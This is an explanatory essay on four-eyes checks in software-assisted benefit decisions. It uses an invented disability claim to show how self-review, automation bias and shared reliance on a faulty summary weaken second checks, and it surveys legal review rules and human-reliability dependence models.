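# Four-eyes checks in automated administrative decisions: what happens when the drafter is also the reviewer

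## What a four-eyes check is and how it becomes self-review

A four-eyes check requires two people to examine a decision before it takes effect or counts as checked. Banks use it for large payments, and public agencies use it for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as awarding a grant, issuing a licence or refusing a benefit. An agency that prepares its decisions with software often offers the check as reassurance that more than one person reviews the software's output before it affects a citizen.

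The four-eyes rule is usually meant to catch mistakes, deter abuse and spread responsibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, lists the check in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) among practical ways to keep human supervision of automated systems effective. The EDPS reasons that a second person can detect occasional mistakes, limit the effect of one person's biases and strengthen accountability. A German federal directive of 2004, reprinted in the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Rules on Integrity*, is mainly concerned with deterrence. In areas of work especially vulnerable to corruption, it requires several staff members or units to take part in an operation or check it. Where the law or practical difficulties rule that out, the agency may use random checks or closer supervision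 instead. The European Union's financial rules for its own budget address both mistakes and abuse. They require a check to prevent "errors and irregularities" before anyone authorises an operation, and the person who carries it out must be neither the initiator nor the initiator's subordinate.

A four-eyes rule works differently against corruption than against honest mistakes. An official who wants to pay a cousin must deceive or recruit a colleague, so even a colleague who merely has to sign is some obstacle. The size of that obstacle is open to dispute. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, argued that the rule's reputation as a weapon against corruption lacks both theoretical and empirical justification. An official who makes an honest mistake does not know it is there, and a second signature removes it only if the second person notices it. They may not, since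 people who know that others share a task may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. The subject here is honest mistakes, and corruption is discussed only where a rule written against it also affects who checks for errors.

### One claim in a semi-automated office

Hanna Brandt, an invented claimant, is a 52-year-old warehouse worker with rheumatoid arthritis who applies for a disability benefit. Under the rules, which are also invented, the agency pays if the applicant cannot walk 100 metres on more than half the days in a month. Mrs Brandt's 64-page file contains her form, a letter from her family doctor, blood results and a year of physiotherapy notes.

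The office that handles Mrs Brandt's claim is semi-automated, meaning that software prepares the decision and an official makes it. Real offices work in comparable ways. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) describes Danish public bodies, including two municipalities that administer illness benefits, where software compiles the data on a case and then either suggests the next step to an official or, in simpler cases, decides alone. The paper sets out a range of automation, from software that only presents data, to software that suggests a decision, as in the office handling her claim, to software that decides without anyone's involvement.

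The software processes her claim first. It extracts the passages that look relevant, writes a one-page summary and proposes an outcome. All of this is system advice, which here means anything the software supplies to the official, whether a proposed outcome, a score, a summary of evidence or a draft text. On page 41 of the file, the physiotherapist noted that Mrs Brandt walks 200 metres on a good day, but that on four or five days a week she does not get past her front door. The summary includes the 200 metres but omits the other days, and the software proposes a refusal.

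An official, the drafter, opens the case and sees the summary beside a proposed letter. The full file is one click away. The drafter may accept, edit or reject the proposal. In this case the drafter corrects the spelling of a street name, rewrites one stiff sentence and accepts the refusal.

Somebody must approve the letter before it goes out, and this approval is the four-eyes check. A reviewer is anyone who examines a draft or an issued decision for errors, so the person who approves the letter is Mrs Brandt's first reviewer. The reviewer approves it, and Mrs Brandt receives her refusal.

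After that, the agency may look at a decision again in two ways. The first is quality review, in which an agency checks its own decisions, usually by sample, to find and measure errors. Roehl and Crompvoets report that Danish agencies often regard this work as external to the units that decide cases, and that it deals with the decision process in general more than with single decisions. Mrs Brandt's agency draws a sample of its issued decisions each month. If it samples one in fifty, it will most likely never review her refusal. She can, however, ask for a reconsideration, in which the agency takes a fresh look at an issued decision at the request of the person affected. An appeal would instead go to a court or tribunal.

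According to the organisation chart, up to four officials may consider this claim after the software has processed it. Whether this gives Mrs Brandt close to four chances of a correct decision depends on who they are and what they read.

### How the error enters

The refusal is an advice-induced error, meaning an error the drafter makes because the system's advice was wrong or incomplete. An official with only a paper file might also have misread page 41, or overlooked it when tired, but such errors would vary from one official to the next. A software fault can expose every official who opens this type of file to the same error.

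The drafter did not consult page 41, although it was available. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice, or to stop looking when the system reports nothing, despite evidence to the contrary. Mrs Brandt's file can illustrate both kinds of failure.

One error is acting on wrong advice, which researchers who study how people work with machines call an error of commission. For example, the drafter reads in a summary that the claimant can walk 200 metres and refuses the claim, although the file contradicts the summary.

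The other is an error of omission, in which the drafter misses a problem that the system does not flag. Suppose that Mrs Brandt's form mentions a hospital consultant whose report never reached the agency. The software warns of missing evidence only when the agency has requested the document, and nobody requested this one. The drafter sees no warning, takes this to mean that the file is complete, and does not write to the hospital. A reviewer will find this sort of error harder to spot than the first, because the draft contains no false statement.

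Not every advice-induced error involves automation bias. If a clerk had failed to scan page 41, the drafter would have had no contrary evidence to neglect, and even the most sceptical reader of the screen would have refused the claim. Roehl and Crompvoets describe a real case of this type. The Danish tax authorities supply the illness-benefit system with salary data, using codes to mark the kind of salary. They sometimes change the codes without clear warning, so salary figures reach the software wrong or not at all. Reading the screen more closely does not correct such an error. Somebody has to get information from outside the system, by telephoning the employer or, in the invented case, the physiotherapist.

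Where bias does operate, having a human drafter may make little difference. If an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent in effect to an automated one, and it cites the label "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. On that view, the software had in substance already decided Mrs Brandt's claim, and the drafter of her letter only corrected a spelling mistake. The approval step might then be the first time a person really examines her claim, which makes the choice of reviewer more important.

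### Four ways two checks become one

In self-review, the person or software model that produced a draft also reviews it, whereas a separate review is done by someone who took no part in the draft. A workflow that requires two steps can still result in self-review, or in a separate review that repeats the original error.

A four-eyes check most simply becomes self-review when the same official performs both steps. Suppose it is August, two of the office's five caseworkers are on leave, and the software lets anyone with the right permissions clear the approval queue. The drafter of Mrs Brandt's letter opens it again after lunch and approves it. The log now shows a draft at 10.12 and an approval at 14.40, and an auditor who counts approvals without comparing user names will count a completed check. The second look may still do some good, because people do find their own typing errors and a few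 hours' distance helps. But the drafter already decided that morning that the summary is a fair account of the file, and has no new reason to turn to page 41. An agency can prevent this fairly cheaply by having the software block approval from the account that made the draft.

A four-eyes check can also become self-review at reconsideration, when the same official handles the complaint. Mrs Brandt writes to say that she has not left her flat since Tuesday and that this is a normal week. The agency passes her letter to the drafter, who knows the file best. The drafter needs no time to read the file and can correct an obvious slip the same day. The complaint also adds something the August approval lacked, which is evidence of where the decision went wrong. But the drafter now has a decision to defend. A drafter who remembers a claimant who walks 200 metres may read the letter as exaggeration,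 while a colleague with no memory of the case might see it as a reason to check the physiotherapy notes.

Now suppose that the office has enough staff and follows its rules. A second official, who has never heard of Mrs Brandt, has forty approvals to finish that morning and approves the letter after reading only the letter, the summary and the proposed outcome on the approval screen. The official can confirm that the letter follows from the summary, and would also catch a citation of the wrong paragraph or a refusal whose stated reasons support an award, so the step has some value. But reading this material cannot reveal the missing half of the physiotherapist's note. This is separate review, and it satisfies any rule that only counts people, yet on the point that decides the claim the second official has repeated the drafter's reading of the software's summary. Quality review can fail in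 the same way. If the quality reviewer also reads only the summary, the agency records the refusal as correct, and its published error rate will understate the errors in its decisions.

The remaining way a four-eyes check becomes self-review is through software. The agency adds an automatic check, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language) compares each draft with the file and lists contradictions. If the same model wrote the summary, this is self-review as much as the August approval was. A poor scan, or a weakness in handling sentences that state a figure and then qualify it, may have caused the original omission, and whatever the cause was, it may well have the same effect when the model processes page 41 again. Two products with different names can run on the same underlying model, so an agency may end up with this arrangement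 without having chosen it. If the result appears on the approval screen, a line reporting no contradictions is also system advice, and it gives the human reviewer one more reason not to open the file.

These can occur together in one claim. Mrs Brandt's letter could pass the model's check, then be approved in a hurry based on the summary, and finally be reconsidered by the original drafter. The record would show three checks after the draft, although nobody had read page 41. This invented claim can show only how the failure happens. Experiments and agency records are needed to show how often repeated checks of this kind fail and how much better a different reviewer does.

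### A separate person and an independent judgement

The user names in a log show whether the drafter and the reviewer are different people, but not whether their judgements are independent. The more a drafter's mistake raises the chance that the reviewer will make the same mistake, or fail to notice it, the less independent the reviewer's judgement is.

A reviewer's independence in this sense is a matter of degree and varies by type of error. The official with forty approvals may judge matters of form, such as whether the letter cites the right rule, almost independently of the drafter, but rely almost entirely on the drafter for whether Mrs Brandt can walk. Calling that official an independent reviewer would be misleading without specifying which types of error.

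The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the four-eyes check. In a sequential check, one person decides and another then confirms or challenges the decision, as in Mrs Brandt's office. In a parallel check, two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's decision. The EDPS considers the sequential form well suited to administrative settings where there is time to deliberate, and says the parallel form reduces the bias that a first judgement introduces.

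In an office that relies on software, though, the parallel form removes only part of the dependence. If two officials assess Mrs Brandt's claim in separate rooms but both begin with the summary, neither can influence the other, yet both will read that she walks 200 metres and may well agree on a refusal. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, but much of it would come from the same faulty summary. To protect the second judgement, the agency would have to withhold both the system advice and the colleague's conclusion, at least until the reviewer has recorded a view. In blind review, the reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the draft outcome, the system advice or both.

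A reviewer can reach an independent judgement and then set it aside because of rank. A junior official who reads the whole file may find page 41, conclude that the refusal is wrong, and still approve it because the drafter is also the official's supervisor. The European Union's bar on verification by subordinates addresses this problem, which would persist even if the reviewer had never seen the software's summary.

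A drafter who returned to a claim after several months, without seeing the old draft, might give a partly independent second judgement. But an agency can hardly rely on drafters forgetting their earlier reasoning, and a benefit claimant cannot wait that long, so in practice an independent judgement usually requires at least a separate person.

Independence also does not guarantee a good review. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would be independent of the drafter but would not help Mrs Brandt. She needs a reviewer who has not already accepted the summary, and who has the time and authority to read the physiotherapist's note in the file to the end and change the decision.

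## Legal rules on who may review a decision

The oldest legal principle on who may review a decision is the maxim *nemo judex in causa sua*, that no one should be a judge in their own cause. Strictly, it applies only to people with a stake in the outcome, such as money or a family tie. The official who drafted Mrs Brandt's refusal gains nothing from it, so applying the maxim to that official requires a further argument, which legal writers have mostly taken from psychology.

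### The case for a different reviewer, and the case against

De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, makes that argument for competition law, under which authorities fine companies for fixing prices. Investigators who have put months or years of effort and their reputation into a case become unwilling to adopt a decision that contradicts their earlier work. They also tend to interpret new evidence as support for what they already believe. The result is tunnel vision, even when investigators act in good faith. The effect is presumably stronger after a two-year investigation than after twenty minutes with a benefit claim, so the argument applies only in part to Mrs Brandt's drafter.

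Public confidence is another reason to separate drafter and reviewer, even if drafters could review their own work perfectly. A claimant who loses twice before the same official cannot tell whether the second review was honest or a formality. The European Commission had this problem in its competition cases. De Cooman recounts that before 1982 the director in charge of a case generally chaired the oral hearing at which the accused company defended itself, which fed the complaint that the Commission was judge, jury and prosecutor at once. The Commission responded by creating the post of Hearing Officer, which it later made more independent of the investigating team.

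The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also has a managerial reason. In the explanation of its 2019 rule on reviews, published on GovInfo, the department says it expects reviews based only on the first adjudicator's record to provide feedback for targeted training. If the outcome changes when the evidence is the same, the cause must be how someone read the file or applied the rules.

The argument for sending a complaint back to the drafter, who already knows the file, is mainly that it saves time and money. Dutch law gives a rough idea of the delay that a more elaborate separation can add. An agency normally has six weeks to decide an objection, but twelve if it uses an advisory committee with an outside chair. De Cooman accepts that the separation he proposes would prolong proceedings, but considers the delay worthwhile if it prevents a successful challenge later.

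A reviewer who did not draft the decision may also add less than expected. De Cooman borrows the term "diagnostic momentum" from medicine for the habit of continuing what someone else began, especially someone more senior, without considering new information.

As in Mrs Brandt's case, a drafter can easily correct an obvious slip but is badly placed to reassess disputed evidence. Most of the rules below apply to all complaints, whichever of the two they involve.

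### Rules that exclude the first official

Marseille and Wever (2022) explain in *Oplossingsgerichte bezwaarbehandeling in de Algemene wet bestuursrecht* that a person in the Netherlands who disagrees with a decision must normally object to the body that made it before going to court. The agency therefore reviews its own decision, but the General Administrative Law Act separates the people who make the decision from those who review it.

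The first separation between drafter and reviewer applies to the hearing. Under Article 7:5, in the English version in the Legislationline database, an official who hears an objection alone must have taken no part in preparing the contested decision. If several people hear it, most of them, including whoever leads the hearing, must have taken no part. These rules do not apply when the administrative body itself, its chair or one of its members conducts the hearing. KCBR's *Checklist ambtelijk horen in bezwaar* (2024), a Dutch government guide to such hearings, allows the lawyer handling the objection to hear it alone only if he or she did not help to prepare the original decision. For a larger panel, the guide suggests a chair, that lawyer and the policy official concerned. A drafter can therefore attend and explain the file without leading the hearing.

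The second separation concerns the decision on the objection. A body can give officials a mandate to decide in its name. According to a document from Delfland, a Dutch water board, if a person took the contested decision under a mandate, Article 10:3 does not allow the body to give that same person a mandate to decide the objection.

The two articles exclude different people. Suppose one official drafts Mrs Brandt's refusal and another signs it under a mandate. Under Article 7:5, neither may hear her objection alone if both helped to prepare the decision. Article 10:3, by its wording, bars only the signatory from deciding the objection, though the Act's general duty to act without bias might still exclude the drafter.

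The Act also lets an agency skip the hearing in some cases, including when it grants the objection in full and nobody else's interests can suffer. This allows the agency to correct an obvious mistake without bringing in new people. It can also skip the hearing when the objection is clearly unfounded. This exception is riskier, because someone who has relied on a faulty summary may well judge a correct objection to be clearly unfounded.

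Dutch case law limits how far the reviewer can be separated from the agency. The reconsideration must stay within the agency's direct influence, so the agency may not authorise someone outside its hierarchy to decide on its behalf. An outside committee can advise, and if the agency departs from the advice it must give its reasons and send the advice to the claimant with the decision.

Under the current federal regulation, eCFR's *Review of decisions*, an American veteran has one year to choose between a higher-level review and an appeal to a separate board. A higher-level adjudicator within the same agency conducts the higher-level review, according to the statute reproduced as CustomsMobile's *Higher-level review by the agency of original jurisdiction*. Under 38 CFR 3.2601, the reviewer must be an experienced adjudicator who did not participate in the earlier decision. PsychArmor (2022),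 an organisation that trains people who work with veterans, describes the reviewer in the same terms. The reviewer generally works in a different office, according to Zellmer's *Veterans (VA) Appeals Reform* (2018).

The higher-level adjudicator decides afresh, without deferring to the first decision, although findings in the veteran's favour normally stand. However, VA's *Higher-Level Review* tells applicants that they cannot submit new evidence and must choose another route if they have any. Under such a rule, Mrs Brandt could rely on the physiotherapist's note, which was in her file from the start, but not on her later letter about being unable to leave her flat. The reviewer could not accept the missing hospital report from her, but could send the claim back if the agency had failed in its duty to help her obtain it.

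Federal rules on American food assistance, in 7 CFR 273.15, are stricter about supervisors. The official who conducts a hearing must have no personal stake or involvement in the case and must have taken no direct part in the original determination. He or she must also not be the immediate supervisor of the worker who took the action. (The programme has a federal quality-control system too, but that samples cases and gives the claimant no remedy.)

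English homelessness law relies on seniority instead. When a council officer reviews a colleague's decision that the council owes someone no housing, the Homelessness (Review Procedure etc.) Regulations 2018 require the reviewer to be senior to that colleague and to have had no involvement in the original decision. A senior reviewer can overrule a colleague without worrying about the consequences, unlike the junior official described earlier. But a direct superior may have trained the drafter, set the office's targets or approved the letter. The English and American rules each address one of these risks, and an agency can avoid both by choosing a senior reviewer from another team.

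Under the English regulations, a reviewer who finds a deficiency in the original decision but still intends to decide against the applicant must first tell the applicant so, give reasons and invite a response. This makes it harder for the reviewer to quietly repair a weak refusal by writing better reasons for it.

A senior colleague who reviews a decision is not independent in the way a court is. In *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003), the House of Lords accepted that a council's own reviewing officer was not an independent tribunal. It found the arrangement lawful because the applicant could afterwards appeal to a court on points of law. The court in such an appeal does not normally decide the facts again, so the council's review may be the last full check for factual errors such as a misread medical note.

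Australia has made reviewing a specialised post. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, selected officials serve as authorised review officers, and a claimant normally needs an internal review before going to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The benefits agency describes these officers as experienced staff who had no part in the original decision. In practice, however, the agency for years often had the original decision-maker look at a complaint first.

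### Remedies before the body that decided

Spanish law lets a person ask the body that made a decision to reconsider it, through a remedy called the *recurso de reposición*. Under Law 39/2015, it is available against decisions that exhaust the administrative route, meaning that no higher administrative authority can hear an ordinary appeal. It is optional, and the person affected may go straight to court instead. A person who receives a written decision has one month to file, and the body has one month to reply.

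The law specifies which body reviews a decision but does not require a different official within that body to handle the review. Spain's general rules on when officials must withdraw from a case list grounds such as personal interest, kinship, friendship and enmity, but not having prepared the earlier decision. An agency may still assign the file to someone new. If it does not, the drafter may prepare the answer to a complaint against their own work.

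Both the Dutch and Spanish remedies start with the body that made the decision, but only Dutch law restricts which of its staff may review it. The Spanish model is useful for mistakes the agency will readily admit, because the agency has only a month to decide, while a court case is slow and expensive. When the reading of the evidence is disputed, the citizen's main protection under the Spanish model is the option to skip this review and go straight to court.

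### Rules written for automated decisions

Laws on automation mostly deal first with whether any human took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, but the article does not specify who must intervene or whether the intervener may have been involved before.

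Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that prescribe some human role in public-sector algorithms and sorted them by the principle each emphasised.

| Approach | Documents | What the approach requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Limits or safeguards where no human takes part |
| Emphasising discretion | 14 | A human who can depart from the software's recommendation |
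| Requiring "meaningful" input | 7 | Human involvement that is more than a formality |

Green searched for recent legislation and guidance and added documents on controversial American tools for criminal justice and child welfare, so the collection is not a representative sample of the world's laws. The added documents account for ten of the fourteen in the discretion group. The three categories still show what policymakers were worried about, but none of them depends on whether a second person checks the first person's work.

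Green argues that a restriction on solely automated decisions protects few people. In high-stakes areas, a human usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction does not apply. Where it would apply, an agency can read it literally and avoid it by adding a nominal human step. Documents that require meaningful input are meant to close this gap. According to Green, they suggest that the human must have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works and weigh all relevant information without depending on the software, but they give no standard for deciding when an official has done enough. He proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works and obtain public approval.

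European case law has since narrowed the gap that Green describes. In a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a customer. The same reasoning might apply to a benefit agency whose officials nearly always follow the outcome a system proposes. Whether a decision counted as automated would then depend on how officials use the proposal, and a signature on the letter would do little to show that a person had made the decision.

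The United Kingdom put the test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data like Mrs Brandt's. It is clearer than the wording of Article 22 that merely rubber-stamping a decision is not enough, but it sets no minimum reading time, does not list documents to open and does not require a second person. Whether an official who edits one sentence and accepts the refusal is meaningfully involved would be arguable.

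### Two people for a face, one for a benefit

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the most likely uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

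The word "separately" suggests a parallel check, which the EDPS distinguishes from approval by a second official. The Act's preamble makes the requirement less demanding. One of the two checkers can be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of their separate verifications may be enough. Both checkers start from the same proposed match. Face-recognition software searches for the most similar face in its database, so when it is wrong, both checkers tend to see the same convincing lookalike. If the software misses a match, there is no identification to verify and the two-person rule doesn't apply.

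The AI Act has no comparable rule for benefits. It classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, the same broad category as remote biometric identification. It requires at least one competent and trained person to oversee these systems, with the power to override their output. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they perform only a preparatory task and do not profile people. An agency might claim this exemption for software that only summarises files, although a summary caused the error in Mrs Brandt's case.

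These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and benefit eligibility, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

For benefit systems, the Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, mainly by requiring that those overseeing a high-risk system can remain aware of it (Article 14(4)(b)). De Cooman agrees with critics who consider awareness an insufficient safeguard, and argues that an authority should have to prove that its officials did not over-rely on the software. In cartel screening, software searches market data for signs of collusion, and a flag may lead to a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection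 of a company's offices. De Cooman proposes a four-eyes rule for this screening, under which people independent of the investigators would check how the investigators had used the flag.

France and Belgium already have a suitable structure, since one part of each competition authority investigates and another decides. The European Commission does not separate the two functions in this way. De Cooman thinks the Commission is unlikely to split its competition department, and proposes giving the task to the Hearing Officer, who already protects companies' procedural rights during investigations.

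Under the proposal, instead of just approving a draft, the reviewer has to ask what the investigators examined besides the flag. That would be a good question for Mrs Brandt's drafter too. But De Cooman supports the proposal by analogy with the separation of investigation from fining, not with a trial of the check itself, and his examples show how narrow a second review can be. The Belgian decision-making body has described its task as checking the accuracy, consistency, completeness and reliability of the data the investigator put forward. A reviewer confined to that data could miss evidence that neither the software nor the investigator had selected.

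None of the rules on who may review a decision prevents the reviewer from seeing the system's advice. A Dutch hearing official, an English senior officer or an American higher-level adjudicator can be new to a claim and still begin with the software's summary. American veterans' law requires the reviewer to decide afresh, but this removes only the duty to defer to the first decision.

Dutch law gives the claimant a partial way around the shared summary. The agency must normally make the documents in the case available for at least a week before a hearing. The claimant can submit further documents until ten days before the hearing and can ask the agency to hear witnesses there. Mrs Brandt could point to page 41 herself, or bring the physiotherapist. But this helps only after a refusal, and only if she objects. Green makes the same criticism of rights to human intervention in general, because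 many people lack the means and knowledge to use them.

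## How much a second check adds when errors are shared

### The chance that an error survives

A wrong decision leaves the agency when the drafter makes an error and the reviewer misses it. The chance that both happen is:

drafter's error rate × reviewer's chance of missing the error, given that the drafter made it

The share of decisions with a drafting error that gets past review is always the drafters' error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers miss. If an agency's drafters get 800 of 10,000 decisions wrong (8%) and its reviewers miss 20% of those errors, 160 decisions (1.6%) go out wrong.

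The second factor is hard to know. An agency may have only a general figure for its reviewers, perhaps from a test in which they missed 20% of the errors planted in a set of complete files. Multiplying 8% by that 20% gives the right answer only if reviewers miss the drafters' real errors no more often than the planted ones. *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2021), a set of engineering lecture notes, defines two events as independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other, and as positively dependent if one makes the other more likely. The concern here is positive dependence between the drafter's misses and the reviewer's. Mrs Brandt's reviewer, who saw only the summary, might do well in a test with complete files and still miss the error in her refusal.

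Two officials can also make the same errors without sharing software or speaking to each other, because some files are harder than others. Suppose half of 10,000 files are easy and any official gets 2% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and any official gets 14% wrong. Each official's overall error rate is 8%. Two officials working separately will both be wrong on about 100 files, 98 of them hard, rather than the 64 expected from multiplying 8% by 8%. Blind review removes the influence of the draft, but it does not make the hard files easier for the second official.

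Even where rules require a second check, people seldom do it independently. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, describes research by Westbrook and colleagues on nurses who give medicines in hospital. The nurses did the mandatory double check more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were independent in only 1% of cases. The researchers found no significant association between mandatory double checks and medication errors.

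### Five levels of dependence

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need to estimate how often one operator will fail to catch another's mistake. Swain and Guttmann proposed a method in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final edition 1983). They treated dependence as a continuum and picked five points on it, from zero to complete.

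Each level has a formula for the conditional miss rate, which is how often the reviewer misses an error that the drafter has made. The formula starts from the basic miss rate, N, which is how often the reviewer would miss an error if the drafter's work had no effect on the review. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the five equations from the final edition. The table applies them to the 800 wrong drafts, with N = 0.2.

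| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Value when N = 0.2 | Errors left out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 160 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 | 192 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | about 0.31 | about 251 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.60 | 480 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 800 |

Yang and Park point out that all five are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)N, in which a is the degree of dependence. It is 5% at the low level, 14.3% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. One way to read the formula is that the reviewer is certain to miss a share a of the errors and misses the rest at the usual rate, N. At high dependence, the reviewer is then certain to miss 400 of the 800 errors and catches 80% of the other 400, which leaves 480 undetected.

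On this reading, an agency with a high level of dependence gains little from training its reviewers to be more careful. If training halved their basic miss rate to 10%, they would still miss 440 errors. If the agency instead lowered dependence from high to moderate, without making reviewers more careful, they would miss about 251. Dependence also reduces the effectiveness of good reviewers more than that of mediocre ones. Reviewers with a basic miss rate of only 1% would miss 8 errors at zero dependence, about 48 at low dependence and 404 at high dependence.

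Adding more reviewers may not help much either. Swain and Guttmann simplified longer chains of tasks by assuming that each step depends only on the one immediately before it, which they admitted was not entirely valid. Under that assumption, three reviewers in a row, each with high dependence on the one before, would reduce the 800 errors to about 173. But suppose that dependence is high because half the errors come from a software summary, and all three reviewers read only that summary. Those 400 errors would survive every review, while the other 400 would fall to about 3, leaving about 403 in total.

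### Where self-review falls

Swain and Guttmann left the analyst to choose the level of dependence. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, or closely related in function. It also rises when the people who do them are similar in status, training and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts who hesitate between two levels to choose the higher. They thought zero dependence between a worker and a checker was "most unusual", and complete dependence between two people was also unusual, though less so.

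Swain and Guttmann illustrated the levels of dependence with a person who fills in a tax return and then checks it. If the person adds a column of figures from top to bottom and immediately adds it the same way again, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding the column upwards the second time reduces dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 that the person read as an 8 may look like an 8 again. If the person waits 24 hours and doesn't look at the earlier work, they will probably have forgotten the calculation, and the analyst may assume zero dependence for arithmetic. But people tend to misread an ambiguous instruction the same way each time, so Swain and Guttmann assigned high or complete dependence to errors of interpretation.

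By analogy, if a drafter approves the letter after lunch, the review's dependence on the draft might be anywhere from low to high for a wrong date or a miscalculated payment, based on how the drafter checks it. High or complete dependence is more plausible for the question of whether Mrs Brandt can walk 100 metres on most days, because the drafter has already interpreted the evidence. A language model that checks its own summary may repeat its errors, like the person who adds the column downwards twice.

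The tax example also applies when the drafter and reviewer are different people. If a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm cannot detect the error, since its calculations rest entirely on what the customer supplied. Swain and Guttmann classed this as complete dependence. The official who approves Mrs Brandt's refusal after reading only the summary likewise relies entirely on that summary for the point that decides her claim.

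All these levels rest on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann called their figures interim values and chose them because they produced believable answers. They first tried placing the three middle levels at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way along the scale, but rejected this because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed far too large. They told analysts to use real data wherever it existed. According to Yang and Park, the figures have no documented technical basis, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

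Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments in which student operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which the student failed at both actions. The same student also performed both actions, so the results do not measure how well a second official checks a first. The table above shows how strongly dependence affects the outcome, but it cannot be used to predict how many errors a particular office will issue.

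In later guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks analysts to identify how two failures are related and then to model how the first changes the context of the second task. In a benefit office, an analyst would ask what the drafter's mistake changed for the reviewer. In Mrs Brandt's case, the mistake produced a finished letter that agreed with the summary, so the reviewer had less reason to open the file.

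### Why a low overturn rate can mislead

Reviewers may be good at finding some errors and bad at finding others, and a single level of dependence doesn't show this difference. Suppose that 500 of the 800 wrong drafts contain errors caused by the software's advice, and the other 300 contain errors unrelated to the software. Reviewers who see the advice catch 30% of the advice-induced errors, while those who review blind catch 80% of them. Both groups catch 80% of the other errors. These percentages are invented, and the example does not yet account for false alarms, in which a reviewer changes a correct decision.

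| | Reviewers who see the advice | Blind reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-induced errors caught, out of 500 | 150 | 400 |
| Other errors caught, out of 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Errors left | 410 | 160 |
| Overturn rate, out of 10,000 decisions | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Both groups received the same drafts, but the first group's rate is lower because it missed 250 more errors. A manager who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the first group had received better drafts.

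A low overturn rate can also mean that the drafts are good. If drafters made only 488 errors and blind reviewers caught 80% of them, the overturn rate would again be 3.9%, but only about 98 errors would remain instead of 410. The rate depends on both the number of errors drafters make and the share that reviewers catch, and the agency cannot separate the two without other evidence of which decisions were wrong.

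False alarms complicate the comparison because careless or overzealous reviewers can raise the overturn rate by wrongly changing correct decisions. If reviewers did this to 2% of the 9,200 correct drafts, they would add 184 overturns and 184 new errors. Blind reviewers might do it more often, since they lack whatever useful information the system's advice contains. In the example, their advantage would disappear if working blind led them to wrongly change an extra 2.7% of the correct drafts, or about 250 decisions. An agency that pursues a high overturn rate for its own sake could therefore make its decisions worse.

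Yang and Park's estimation method connects this example with the five levels. If the basic miss rate is the blind reviewers' 20%, the first group's overall degree of dependence is about 39%, a little below the high level. It is about 63% for advice-induced errors and zero for other errors. If the software caused fewer errors, the overall figure would fall even if the reviewers worked exactly as before.

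### How hard a reviewer has reason to look

The examples so far give each reviewer a fixed miss rate, but reviewers also decide how hard to look. A reviewer who expects few errors has less reason to open the file. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this choice for someone checking AI-produced drafts. Lijo, an independent researcher, mainly asks how much time AI saves once people count the errors it lets through.

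In the model, the reviewer decides in advance how many minutes, V, to spend on each draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. This chance rises quickly at first and then more slowly. An error takes some time to repair if the reviewer finds it, and much more time later if it is missed. The reviewer chooses V to minimize the expected total time, including the time that missed errors take up later.

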